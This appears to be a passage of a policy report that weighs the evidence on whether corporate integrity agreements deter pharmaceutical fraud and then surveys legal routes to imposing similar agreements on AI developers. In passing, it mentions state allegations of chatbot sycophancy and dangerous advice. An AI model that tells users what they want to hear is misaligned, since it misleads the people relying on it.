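Neither Public Citizen nor GAO applied the timing test in its count. Public Citizen's count would include a company that settled two old cases and then committed no further violations, while GAO's would omit a company that broke the law throughout its agreement and had that agreement extended.

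### A cost of doing business

Critics argue that large drug companies treat settlements as a business expense. In *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties*, Almashat, Lang and colleagues (2018) extended Public Citizen's count to 2017 and found 37 companies with more than one federal settlement. Pfizer had 14, and GSK and Novartis had nine each. Almashat and colleagues concluded that penalties were too small compared with profits, and prosecutions of executives too rare, to stop companies from breaking the law.

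A company has a financial reason to continue a scheme if the profit exceeds the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, even if its executives don't expect to be caught. A CIA helps only if it raises the penalty or the chance of paying it. Novartis apparently knew how profitable its speaker events were, since the government's complaint cites internal analyses showing a high return on them, with the highest return coming from the fees paid to speakers.

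Delay further weakens the deterrent. Novartis settled the speaker case nine years after the conduct ended, and the managers who had benefited from the extra sales might have left long before. Its chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, said, "We are a different company today", according to AFP's *Novartis pays over $700m to settle US kickbacks case* (2020). If he was right, the settlement penalized new managers and current shareholders for decisions other people made.

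Defenders can use the same delay to argue that many apparent repeat cases involve old conduct. Most of the period covered by the Novartis speaker case came before the company's first agreement. Pfizer also paid nearly $60 million over kickbacks by Biohaven, a company it had bought. The Department of Justice's *Pfizer Agrees to Pay Nearly 60M to Resolve False Claims Allegations* places that conduct before the acquisition, when Pfizer's compliance program did not apply to Biohaven.

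Large companies are also more likely to face repeated fraud cases because they sell more drugs. If each drug had an independent 2% chance of leading to a fraud case in a given decade, a company with five drugs would have about a 0.4% chance of two or more cases, while a company with 50 drugs would have about a 26% chance. The larger company would be far more likely to appear on a list of repeat offenders, even though it would be no worse per drug. But assuming independence favors the company. If the same managers or bonus scheme caused several of the cases, those cases are evidence of a problem with how the company was run.

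Better detection could also produce more cases without any increase in misconduct. Whistleblower suits involving the health department's programs, across all industries, rose from an average of 235 a year in fiscal years 2002–2009 to 451 a year in 2010–2017, according to Almashat and colleagues. But it is hard to credit the CIAs for better detection, since whistleblowers started both of Novartis's kickback suits, and the law firm Akerman dates the one over speaker events to 2011, when the agreement was new. The case would be evidence that the CIA worked if the agreement's own audits had found the scheme and Novartis had reported it.

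The Justice Department has made a better argument for detection. *DOJ Says Corporate Integrity Agreements Are Cornerstone of New Compliance Approach* (Gaffney, 2014) reports a speech in which Stuart Delery, then head of the department's civil division, cited Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer that had falsified records. Ranbaxy's settlement restricted three factories and allowed the government to add others if they had similar problems. The FDA used that power in January 2014, after new allegations of falsified data at another plant. In a simple count this would look like a repeat offense, although it also shows the terms working as intended. However, Delery credited a consent judgment, so the example supports CIAs only indirectly.

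Between 2012–2013 and 2016–2017, the number of federal settlements rose from 22 to 29, while federal penalties fell from $8.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Defenders might also cite the fall in penalties, but Almashat and colleagues knew of no evidence that companies had started to comply. They suggested that prosecutors had become less willing to bring off-label cases, partly because a 2012 appeals court decision, *United States v. Caronia*, protected some truthful off-label promotion as free speech.

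The companies' annual reports to OIG might show which side is right, but they are mostly secret. Public Citizen requested reports on Pfizer's compliance with its 2004 agreement and sued in 2011 after the government, with Pfizer's consent, withheld important parts as confidential business information. By 2018 it still had not obtained the full reports. Outsiders can therefore see when an agreement failed to prevent fraud, but not when a compliance officer stopped a scheme before it cost the government money.

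## Studies of whether conduct changed

Case histories can show that a company broke the law under a CIA, but not how it would have behaved without one. To find that out, researchers need a comparison. They could compare companies' compliance structures, such as policies, training and committees; employees' conduct, such as how much they pay doctors; or the effects on patients and public spending. One of these can change without the others. A company may build everything its agreement requires and keep paying kickbacks, or it may stop paying them while doctors keep prescribing its drug out of habit.

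Most of the evidence on CIAs concerns compliance structures. The best evidence on spending comes from studies of investigations and lawsuits, in which CIAs were at most one factor. No published study appears to compare drug companies that signed a CIA with similar companies that did not.

### Structures and care in nursing homes

The most direct study of CIAs comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) itself. *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009) covers 15 corporations whose agreements over poor care began between June 2000 and December 2005. Together they ran 1,104 homes. OIG's evaluators read the corporations' policies, training records and complaint logs, interviewed their executives, and reviewed 168 reports from the quality monitors.

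All 15 corporations had the written policies, codes of conduct and training that their agreements required. Twelve acted on their monitors' guidance from the start, and the other three resisted until OIG intervened. Each nursing home must have a committee that finds and corrects quality problems, but the committees' minutes showed that homes applied the new systems inconsistently.

The evaluators could not tell whether residents received better care, because they had the usual quality measures but no benchmarks that defined good care. They may still have been able to compare homes under agreements with similar homes that had none. Measuring whether one group improves faster than another doesn't require deciding what score is good enough.

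Some of the praise in the study also comes from people with a stake in the agreements. Executives were describing them to the agency that could exclude their companies, and OIG was judging its own program. The finding that 12 corporations cooperated from the start is more persuasive, because the monitors reported it and the evaluators checked it against written reports. It may still be too optimistic when applied to drug companies, which usually choose their own reviewers.

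### Prescribing after Eli Lilly's settlement

In January 2009 Eli Lilly signed a corporate integrity agreement and agreed to pay $1.415 billion for promoting its antipsychotic olanzapine (Zyprexa) for unapproved uses, including dementia, aggression and sleep disorders. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) examined whether doctors' prescribing changed, using insurance claims from July 2004 to January 2011 to count the adults who started the drug each month. Of the 25,471 new users in the sample, 10,457 had no diagnosis or other prescription that pointed to an approved use.

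Wang and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. In states that had joined the federal case, the rate of new off-label users had been falling by about 1.8% a month, or 20% a year. After the settlement, it rose by about 0.2% a month. The trend for approved uses changed similarly, so the cause probably affected the drug as a whole. They found no statistically clear change in off-label use in states that had sued Lilly separately or had not sued at all.

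This is good evidence that a record settlement with a CIA did not quickly reduce off-label prescribing, but much weaker evidence about Lilly's conduct. The government's allegations covered promotion from 1999 to 2005, so the sales campaign may have ended more than three years before Lilly signed. The doctors it had persuaded could have kept prescribing off-label after it ended. The insurance claims also came from a commercial insurer, UnitedHealth, and would have included few of the older patients with dementia who were central to the case.

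Comparing states cannot isolate the CIA's effect either, because the agreement bound Lilly in all of them. It mainly tests whether a state's involvement in the litigation made its doctors more cautious. For the 11 states that sued and settled separately, Wang and colleagues also tested for a change around each state's own settlement date. Off-label use fell somewhat faster afterward, but with only 408 new off-label users in those states, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

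An earlier study by members of the same team had a more encouraging result. Off-label prescribing of the epilepsy drug gabapentin (Neurontin) fell nationwide after Warner-Lambert, later part of Pfizer, settled a case over the drug's marketing. But generic versions took over at about the same time, and a brand-name manufacturer has little reason to promote a drug once pharmacies fill most prescriptions with a competitor's copy. The fall might have happened without the settlement.

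### Whether kickbacks still pay

Researchers can also examine whether companies have a financial reason to change. Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*, searched Justice Department press releases and found 64 resolved kickback cases against drug manufacturers. Companies resolved 53 through civil settlements alone, and no case ended in a court judgment of liability. Thirty resolutions included a CIA. Eleven companies had more than one settlement, and Novartis had four.

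*Drug company penalties for paying kickbacks to doctors* (Silverman 2026), a report for STAT News, covers 46 cases with complete data. Companies in those cases paid $10.25 billion in penalties, or 2.2% of the $458.6 billion in US revenue that the drugs concerned earned during the years of alleged misconduct. Teva paid $425 million to settle a case over the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, about 1.1% of the drug's $37 billion in revenue.

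These figures allow a rough calculation of deterrence. Suppose a drug brings in $1 billion in revenue while a kickback scheme is running. A penalty of 2.2% would be $22 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $11 million, so the company can expect to gain from the scheme if it adds more than $11 million in profit, or 1.1% of revenue.

The table shows that break-even point as a share of the drug's revenue, for the actual average penalty and for a penalty ten times as large.

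| Chance of paying a penalty | Break-even profit with a 2.2% penalty | Break-even profit with a 22% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.98% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 2.2% | 22% |

A CIA that raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90% would raise the break-even point by less than one percentage point. Even certain detection would not deter a scheme that added 3% of revenue in profit if the company could keep it running and pay the average penalty at the end. To deter such a company, the CIA would have to stop the scheme before most of the profit came in, or expose the company to losses not counted in the 2.2%, such as exclusion or the recovery of executives' bonuses.

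Delay reduces what the penalty costs the company. Liu and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years between the alleged misconduct and the settlement. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, an expected payment of $11 million due in 3.8 years costs it about $8.2 million today.

The calculation is crude, however. It leaves out legal fees, lost reputation, private lawsuits and the cost of carrying out a CIA, all of which make misconduct less attractive. The 2.2% is also an average of penalties that companies actually paid, and a company planning a large scheme might expect to pay more. The percentage could also be too high or too low. When a press release did not separate the kickback penalty from penalties for other violations, Liu and colleagues counted the whole amount, which overstates the kickback penalty. They also assumed that the kickbacks lasted for the entire period alleged, which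 may overstate the revenue and so understate the percentage.

The 2.2% penalty is a share of revenue that includes sales to patients who would have taken the drug anyway, so it is not the share of illegal profit that companies gave back. A scheme that added only 1% to a drug's sales would have lost money at that rate. Liu and colleagues did not estimate how much the kickbacks added to sales.

The study does not establish whether CIAs changed conduct, because it did not compare later conduct in the 30 cases with a CIA and the 34 without one. Reshma Ramachandran, a co-author, told STAT that many repeat offenders had signed CIAs "but there was not much change," though she also said that the delay before settlements makes current conduct hard to judge. The study's findings do fit *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025), which attributes fraud to a combination of inadequate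 expected penalties and imperfect payment rates.

### Investigations that changed hospital care

Hospitals have nevertheless responded strongly to investigations whose penalties were small compared with the money at stake. One case concerned implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. Since 2005 Medicare's rules have excluded coverage for certain patients within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of a procedure to open blocked arteries, because trials had found no benefit. Hospitals billed Medicare for these implants anyway, and Medicare paid. Two whistleblowers sued in 2008, the Justice Department began requesting hospitals' records in March 2010, and nearly 500 hospitals eventually settled for a total of $280 million.

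Howard and McCarthy (2020), in *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care*, studied implants in Florida from 2006 to 2016. Every hospital in the state had reason to fear the investigation, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. Howard and McCarthy instead compared the suspect implants with implants the Justice Department was not investigating, those in patients who already had a dangerous heart rhythm. They estimated that by 2016 there were 22% fewer unnecessary implants than there would have been without the investigation. They also estimated national savings of $2.7 billion over ten years, nearly ten times the settlements.

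Some hospitals got around the rule by waiting until just after day 90. The estimate accounts for this by counting implants up to 180 days after the earlier procedure or heart attack. Implants also fell by 28% among patients without Medicare, whom the investigation did not cover. This suggests that doctors changed their general practice, not just their Medicare billing.

Implants fell by 28% at hospitals that settled and by 20% at hospitals that did not. This comparison is the most useful result for judging CIAs because most of the decline also occurred at hospitals that did not settle. The settlements and their terms could explain only the remaining eight percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Justice Department had also concentrated on hospitals that did many implants, so those that settled may have had more unnecessary procedures to cut.

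In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) found even larger savings from four groups of whistleblower suits. The suits concerned extra payments for unusually costly patients, Botox, the spinal procedure kyphoplasty, and unnecessary admissions at the hospital chain Community Health Systems. For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by combining spending on other kinds of care that had risen in a similar way. The suits led to $1.9 billion in settlements and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion in the first five years after filing.

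That estimate cannot isolate the effect of CIAs for two reasons. Its five-year period starts when the whistleblower files the suit, but a company signs a CIA when the case settles. The median health care suit in Leder-Luis's data took 2.6 years to close, so about half of the period would typically pass before a CIA could begin. The estimate also covers spending at every provider of that kind of care, including the many that were never sued.

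Some of the savings may still have come from CIAs. When Community Health Systems settled in 2014, the Department of Justice announced that a CIA would require the company to hire outside firms to review its inpatient claims. *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers* (Leder-Luis, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes CIAs and exclusion as adding to the force of the lawsuits, but neither version measures how much they added.

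*Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026), the latest study of this kind, has a somewhat better comparison. It covers suits against hospitals that admitted too many patients from their emergency departments. Because the suits began at different times, Howard and Leder-Luis could use hospitals not yet sued to estimate what would have happened without a suit. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points with no increase in deaths, and Medicare saved an estimated $1.3 billion over five years. These results, too, are estimates of the effect of litigation as a whole.

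Lawsuits work less well against small companies that are hard to find and unable to pay. Microeconomic Insights' *Ambulance Taxis* describes ambulance fraud that litigation did little to deter. Requiring Medicare's approval in advance worked much better, because Medicare was more likely to detect fraud and automatically penalized it by refusing to pay. The researchers calculated that a national program starting in 2003 would have cost under $30 million a year to run and saved Medicare about $4.8 billion in total. Some CIAs similarly require a company to record a business need before it pays a doctor, but the company approves its own request.

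Drug marketing may also respond less to enforcement than hospital care does. The defibrillator investigation drew attention to a specific medical rule, backed by trials, that doctors could follow without giving up much, whereas a drug company that stops paying doctors may lose sales of its most important product. Violations are also harder to identify in drug marketing, because judging whether a consulting fee was a bribe is less straightforward than counting the days since a patient's heart attack.

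### When supervision ends

The closest controlled evidence on outside supervision comes from companies under deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) covers 193 such agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019, a third of which required an outside monitor. Companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while a monitor was in place than companies without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

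Gallo and colleagues counted violations of many kinds, from bribery to pollution, and the average company had 46 over the period. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in one group with the change in another. The two groups had similar trends before the agreements, which makes the comparison more credible. The result held when the researchers matched companies on their characteristics and the text of their agreements.

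They also tested whether regulators might have gone easier on companies that already had a monitor. Among companies subject to environmental inspections, they found no drop in inspections while the monitor was in place. This supports the view that violations really fell, although environmental inspectors may behave differently from prosecutors who look for kickbacks.

Monitoring cost roughly 2% of a company's net income, and monitored companies filed fewer patents. Gallo and colleagues suggest that such drawbacks may explain why managers lost interest in compliance once the monitor left. Their results apply only loosely to CIAs, because most drug companies under a CIA have a reviewer who tests samples once a year instead of an on-site monitor. But the pattern is a reason to measure conduct both during a CIA and for several years after it expires.

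Nursing homes relapse in a similar way. Through its Special Focus Facility program, the agency that runs Medicare (CMS) oversees some of the country's worst homes more closely until they improve. In 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported in *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* that nearly two-thirds of the homes in the program between 2013 and 2022 improved enough to graduate but soon had the same kinds of problems again. Homes that kept their improvements had more staff.

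Part of this could be a statistical effect, because if an agency selects homes when they are at their worst, some will look better the next year and worse again later without any lasting change in how they operate. But OIG also blamed the program's heavy reliance on fines, which do not require a home to change its operations. It recommended using other penalties more often, and the Medicare agency disagreed. OIG's criticism gives some support to CIAs, which do require changes in how a company works, though those changes may not last.

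Britain supervises drug marketing much more lightly than a corporate integrity agreement does. The drug industry's trade association set up its own body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, to rule on complaints about marketing. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) reviewed its rulings from 2003 to 2012 and found 74 cases of off-label promotion by 43 companies. Nineteen of the companies broke the rules more than once, ten of them at least three times.

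The authority charged companies between £2,500 and £4,000 for each matter on which it ruled against them. There were 95 such matters involving off-label promotion in ten years, so the charges came to at most £380,000, apart from the cost of failed appeals. Companies also promised to stop, but some broke the promise. ProStrakan, for example, advertised that its ointment could heal anal fissures, though the license covered only pain relief, and reused the advertisement after the authority had ruled against the claim.

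These figures suggest that a promise backed by a small charge does not reliably prevent another breach. They cannot show that British companies behaved worse than American ones under CIAs, because a single misleading claim in an advertisement counted as a breach. Rival companies made 57% of the complaints, and most rulings concerned printed material that anyone in the industry could see. Only eight of the 74 rulings matched a US whistleblower case about the same drug and the same unapproved use. A hidden kickback scheme would probably not have appeared in the British figures.

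### Selection and detection

A comparison of signatories with other companies would have a selection problem, because OIG asks for a CIA when it thinks a company poses a greater risk. Suppose that 40% of signatories would break the law again without a CIA, and that the agreement reduces this to 30%. If 20% of the other companies break the law again, a simple comparison would suggest that CIAs increase repeat violations by ten percentage points, even though they reduce them by ten.

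Better detection can also make a company's record look worse when its conduct has improved. A company might commit ten violations a year, of which the government discovers two. If a CIA reduces the violations to eight, but its audits and reporting duties double the discovery rate from 20% to 40%, the government will learn of about three violations a year instead of two.

Cases that take years to settle can also make a company look better than it is. Gilead settled a kickback case over its HIV drugs in April 2025, and according to Public Citizen the settlement covered promotion from January 2011 to November 2017. A study that ended in 2020 would have missed the case.

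### A study that could settle the question

The best outcome to study would be one researchers can observe whether or not anyone discovers a fraud. Payments to doctors are a good candidate, because companies must report them to the Open Payments database. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) used records of such payments to study the law that created the database. In a comparison across ten states, they found that drug companies spent less on meals after the law and bought them for fewer doctors, while travel payments did not change significantly in the main analysis.

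A study of CIAs could use the same method, comparing companies instead of states. Suppose companies with a new CIA cut their payments from $100 to $70 per doctor, while similar companies that settled without one cut theirs from $100 to $85. The estimated effect of the CIA would be the difference between the two changes, a reduction of $15 per doctor. The researchers would first have to check that payments in the two groups moved in parallel before the settlements.

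Payment data alone would not be enough, since many payments are legal and a dishonest company can hide illegal ones, as Veloxis did. The study should also use Medicare claims to see whether the doctors who receive the most money prescribe more of the company's drug, and whether that link weakens after a CIA. It should follow each company for several years after the agreement expires. OIG could improve the study considerably by giving researchers the companies' annual reports, with trade secrets removed.

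Liu and colleagues' data include 34 kickback cases without a CIA that could serve as a comparison group, but these are too few to show clearly whether CIAs reduce repeat offenses. Even if each of the 64 cases involved a different company, and CIAs halved the rate of repeat offenses from 30% to 15%, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Payment records would give researchers much more data, because they cover every year and thousands of doctors per company.

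Researchers could also compare billing by hospitals and doctors' practices whose cases involved damages just below and just above $1 million, OIG's threshold for a CIA, since those cases should otherwise be similar. This would not work well for drug companies, whose settlements are usually far above the threshold.

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. When OIG is undecided between asking for a CIA and taking no further action, it could choose at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. Companies that clearly need oversight would still get it. Drug cases are so rare that an experiment limited to them might take decades, so OIG would probably have to include other health care companies. For drug makers alone, it might be more practical to vary one part of the CIA at random, such as whether OIG or the company selects the reviewer, and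 compare the problems that the two groups of reviewers find.

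## Legal routes to an agreement with an AI developer

The argument for carrying the corporate integrity agreement over to AI developers has six premises:

1. The agreements improve how companies behave.
2. They do so through devices, such as outside reviews and signed certifications, that do not depend on health care.
3. A legal route exists to impose those devices on an AI developer.
4. Some sanction is strong enough to make the developer keep to them.
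5. Standards exist against which a reviewer could test the developer's work.
6. The reports would reach someone able to act on them.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, and research on drug companies gives the first only modest support. The third could fail because nobody has a legal claim against the developer, or because the claim is too narrow to support the agreement's terms. OIG rarely faces either problem because it can exclude companies from federal health care programs. No agency has comparable power over AI developers, so an agreement would probably have to come out of a lawsuit or an investigation.

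| Route | Who can act | Over what | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Justice Department or a whistleblower | False statements that affect payment under a federal contract | In force; no known case over a frontier developer's safety claims |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | In force; the commission has become more lenient toward AI companies |
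| State consumer-protection law | State attorneys general | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Suits pending against OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breach of the law or of the developer's own safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Breach of similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
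| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duties on general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

### Federal contracts and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer that falsely tells a federal agency it tested a model for a security weakness could be liable under the False Claims Act if the agency pays for the model partly because of that statement. An employee who knew the truth could bring the case. The Justice Department already uses the Act this way for cybersecurity. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal security rules.

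Under the False Claims Act, the government would have to prove that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay, a test the Supreme Court called "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A promise in a safety framework that no contracting officer had read would probably fail it. Agencies could solve this by making compliance with the framework a condition of payment. The small size of the damages may be a bigger obstacle. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and triple damages on a $1 contract would deter little, even with the penalties for each claim.

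Federal contracting has a division of labor like the one between OIG and the Justice Department. The officials who can bar a company from government contracts may instead sign an administrative agreement that keeps the company eligible and requires measures such as an ethics program, regular reports and an independent monitor. These agreements are probably the closest equivalent to CIAs outside health care, and they need no new law. But the officials' main concern is whether the government can trust a contractor, so an agreement would more naturally cover a developer's honesty with its federal customers than the safety of a model it sells to the public.

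The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims to consumers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense, but many companies settle by accepting an order, which often lasts 20 years. If they break the order, the FTC can seek penalties. Its 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, shares many features with a CIA. Facebook paid $5 billion, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and accepted regular reviews by an outside assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter.

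In the 2019 case, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated a 2012 order. Shareholders, including the California teachers' pension fund, also sued in Delaware over the company's privacy failures. They settled in November 2025, on terms set out in Meta's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Shareholders of an AI developer could bring a similar suit if its directors ignored a legal duty, and could ask for changes to the board's oversight in a settlement.

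An FTC order against a frontier developer looks unlikely for now. In September 2025 the commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, but three months later it set aside an existing order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. A later commission could take a different view.

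### State suits against OpenAI and Musk's companies

State attorneys general have been much more active. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can generally seek court orders as well as money. They can also settle without a trial. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patient records, over its claims about how rarely the tool made things up. The settlement required Pieces to explain the accuracy figures in its marketing.

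In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, days after the company filed confidentially to go public, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the subpoena covered advertising, health data, minors, company policies and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*).

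In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate formal inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

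The first large group of suits followed in October, when eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, accused OpenAI of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The allegations also cover "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), which affects the terms a settlement could include.

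On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued several of Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX, the social network X and SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. Virginia's complaint, quoted by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe. SpaceXSI says it acted promptly to tighten its protections after "bad actors" misused the tool.

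None of these suits appears to have settled, but one frontier developer has made safety promises to state attorneys general in a negotiated deal. California and Delaware could object to OpenAI's plan to restructure its business because it began as a nonprofit. After an investigation of about a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta secured concessions under which "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Among other terms, a safety committee of the nonprofit kept the power to halt the release of a model. The states got these terms before any court had found wrongdoing, but their leverage came from charity law, which they could not use against a developer that was a business from the start.

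A consumer-protection suit over a published safety framework would be harder to win than the pending suits. Attorneys general usually do not have to prove that a particular customer relied on a false statement, but the company could argue that few customers read such documents and that phrases like "we take safety seriously" are too vague to be false. A false statement that the company ran a named test before releasing a model would be a much better basis for a case.

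### The Meta judgment

The nearest technology precedent is the judgment that ended the states' case against Meta over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and had collected data on children under 13 in breach of a federal privacy law. Meta disputed this. The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which 29 states and Meta filed on August 26, 2026. They settled in the second week of a trial (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026), and the wider agreement covers four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

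MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) values the settlement at $17.1 billion, while other outlets reported about $18 billion. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, block them overnight by default, and get better at detecting children's ages. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

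The table compares the judgment's machinery with that of a typical drug company's CIA.

| | CIA | Meta judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the outside reviewer | Company; OIG can reject | Company and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree |
| Who receives the findings | Company and OIG; not routinely public | The committee, with public summaries |
| What happens to recommendations | Company must respond | Meta must plan a correction for a material weakness; other advice is not binding |
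| Length | Usually five years, including the reviews | Ten years for most duties, five for the audits |
| Who acts on a breach | OIG, through fixed penalties or exclusion | Participating governments, through a court |

The auditor has more independence than a CIA's reviewer. The settlement gives it access to staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement and What Hinges on Its Rivals*, and it can take concerns directly to the states. It will assess both whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. A CIA reviewer who checks that a consulting contract has the right signatures seldom gets to assess whether that control works.

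Enforcement is slower than under a CIA because the states have to go back to a judge. The courts can also modify the judgment (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B settlements*, 2026), and private parties get no new right to sue over a breach. The most obvious weakness is that the audit ends after five years, halfway through the term. Meta will then have the same duties without the auditor, and companies under deferred prosecution agreements tended to return to their old level of violations once their monitors left.

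The outcomes of New Mexico's separate case against Meta and the other states' settlement suggest that a state may win stricter rules at trial and better supervision by agreement. New Mexico won a court order earlier in August but could not get an independent auditor, according to Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, nevertheless considers the other states' settlement weaker than his own result, Fortune (2026) reports.

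In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent decree that provides broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. The terms must still be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and fall within the general scope of the complaint, according to the joint motion. A judge would therefore have little reason to approve an auditor for biological-weapons tests if the complaint were about chatbots and children, but an auditor would be an obvious remedy if the complaint alleged that a developer had misled customers about those tests. The allegations about hacking agents may let the states suing OpenAI ask for outside checks on how it tests those agents.

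A company that settles also gets a release from some legal claims. Meta agreed to develop and test a prototype that detects users under 13, on condition that the settling attorneys general release child-privacy claims over the data the system needs. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* describes this release as narrow and deliberate. Individuals and school districts keep their own claims. An AI developer would want similar releases, and negotiators would have to make sure they did not cover unrelated conduct.

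### State and European AI laws

California's SB 53 makes it easier to bring a case over a developer's safety framework. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns.

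Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Violations include false statements about risk and failure to follow the company's own framework (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025). The attorney general therefore does not need to show that a user was injured or a customer was misled. If a developer promised to run a test before release and skipped it, that would be enough, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

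California's SB 53 provides for a penalty but not for an auditor or yearly certifications. The attorney general would have to bargain for those, perhaps by offering to drop part of the penalty. The state's general unfair-competition law allows courts to order companies to stop unlawful practices, so it might support a broader order, but courts have not yet tested whether it covers breaches of SB 53.

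New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so New York will have specialist staff who could read an auditor's reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

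These laws mostly hold developers to their own promises. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer can lower its legal risk by promising less, and one that has just paid a penalty for missing a specific test may replace that test with a vaguer commitment. A settlement could prevent this by fixing the company's promises for several years, which may be the best reason to want an agreement in addition to SB 53.

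Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

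The routes available to states would depend heavily on the wording of any federal law overriding state law. If Congress overrode only statutes written for AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would no longer apply, but attorneys general could still use the consumer-protection laws that worked against Meta. A broader ban could block both options. The Senate draft might also create a new federal route, since an agency that can block a model could agree to its release on conditions.

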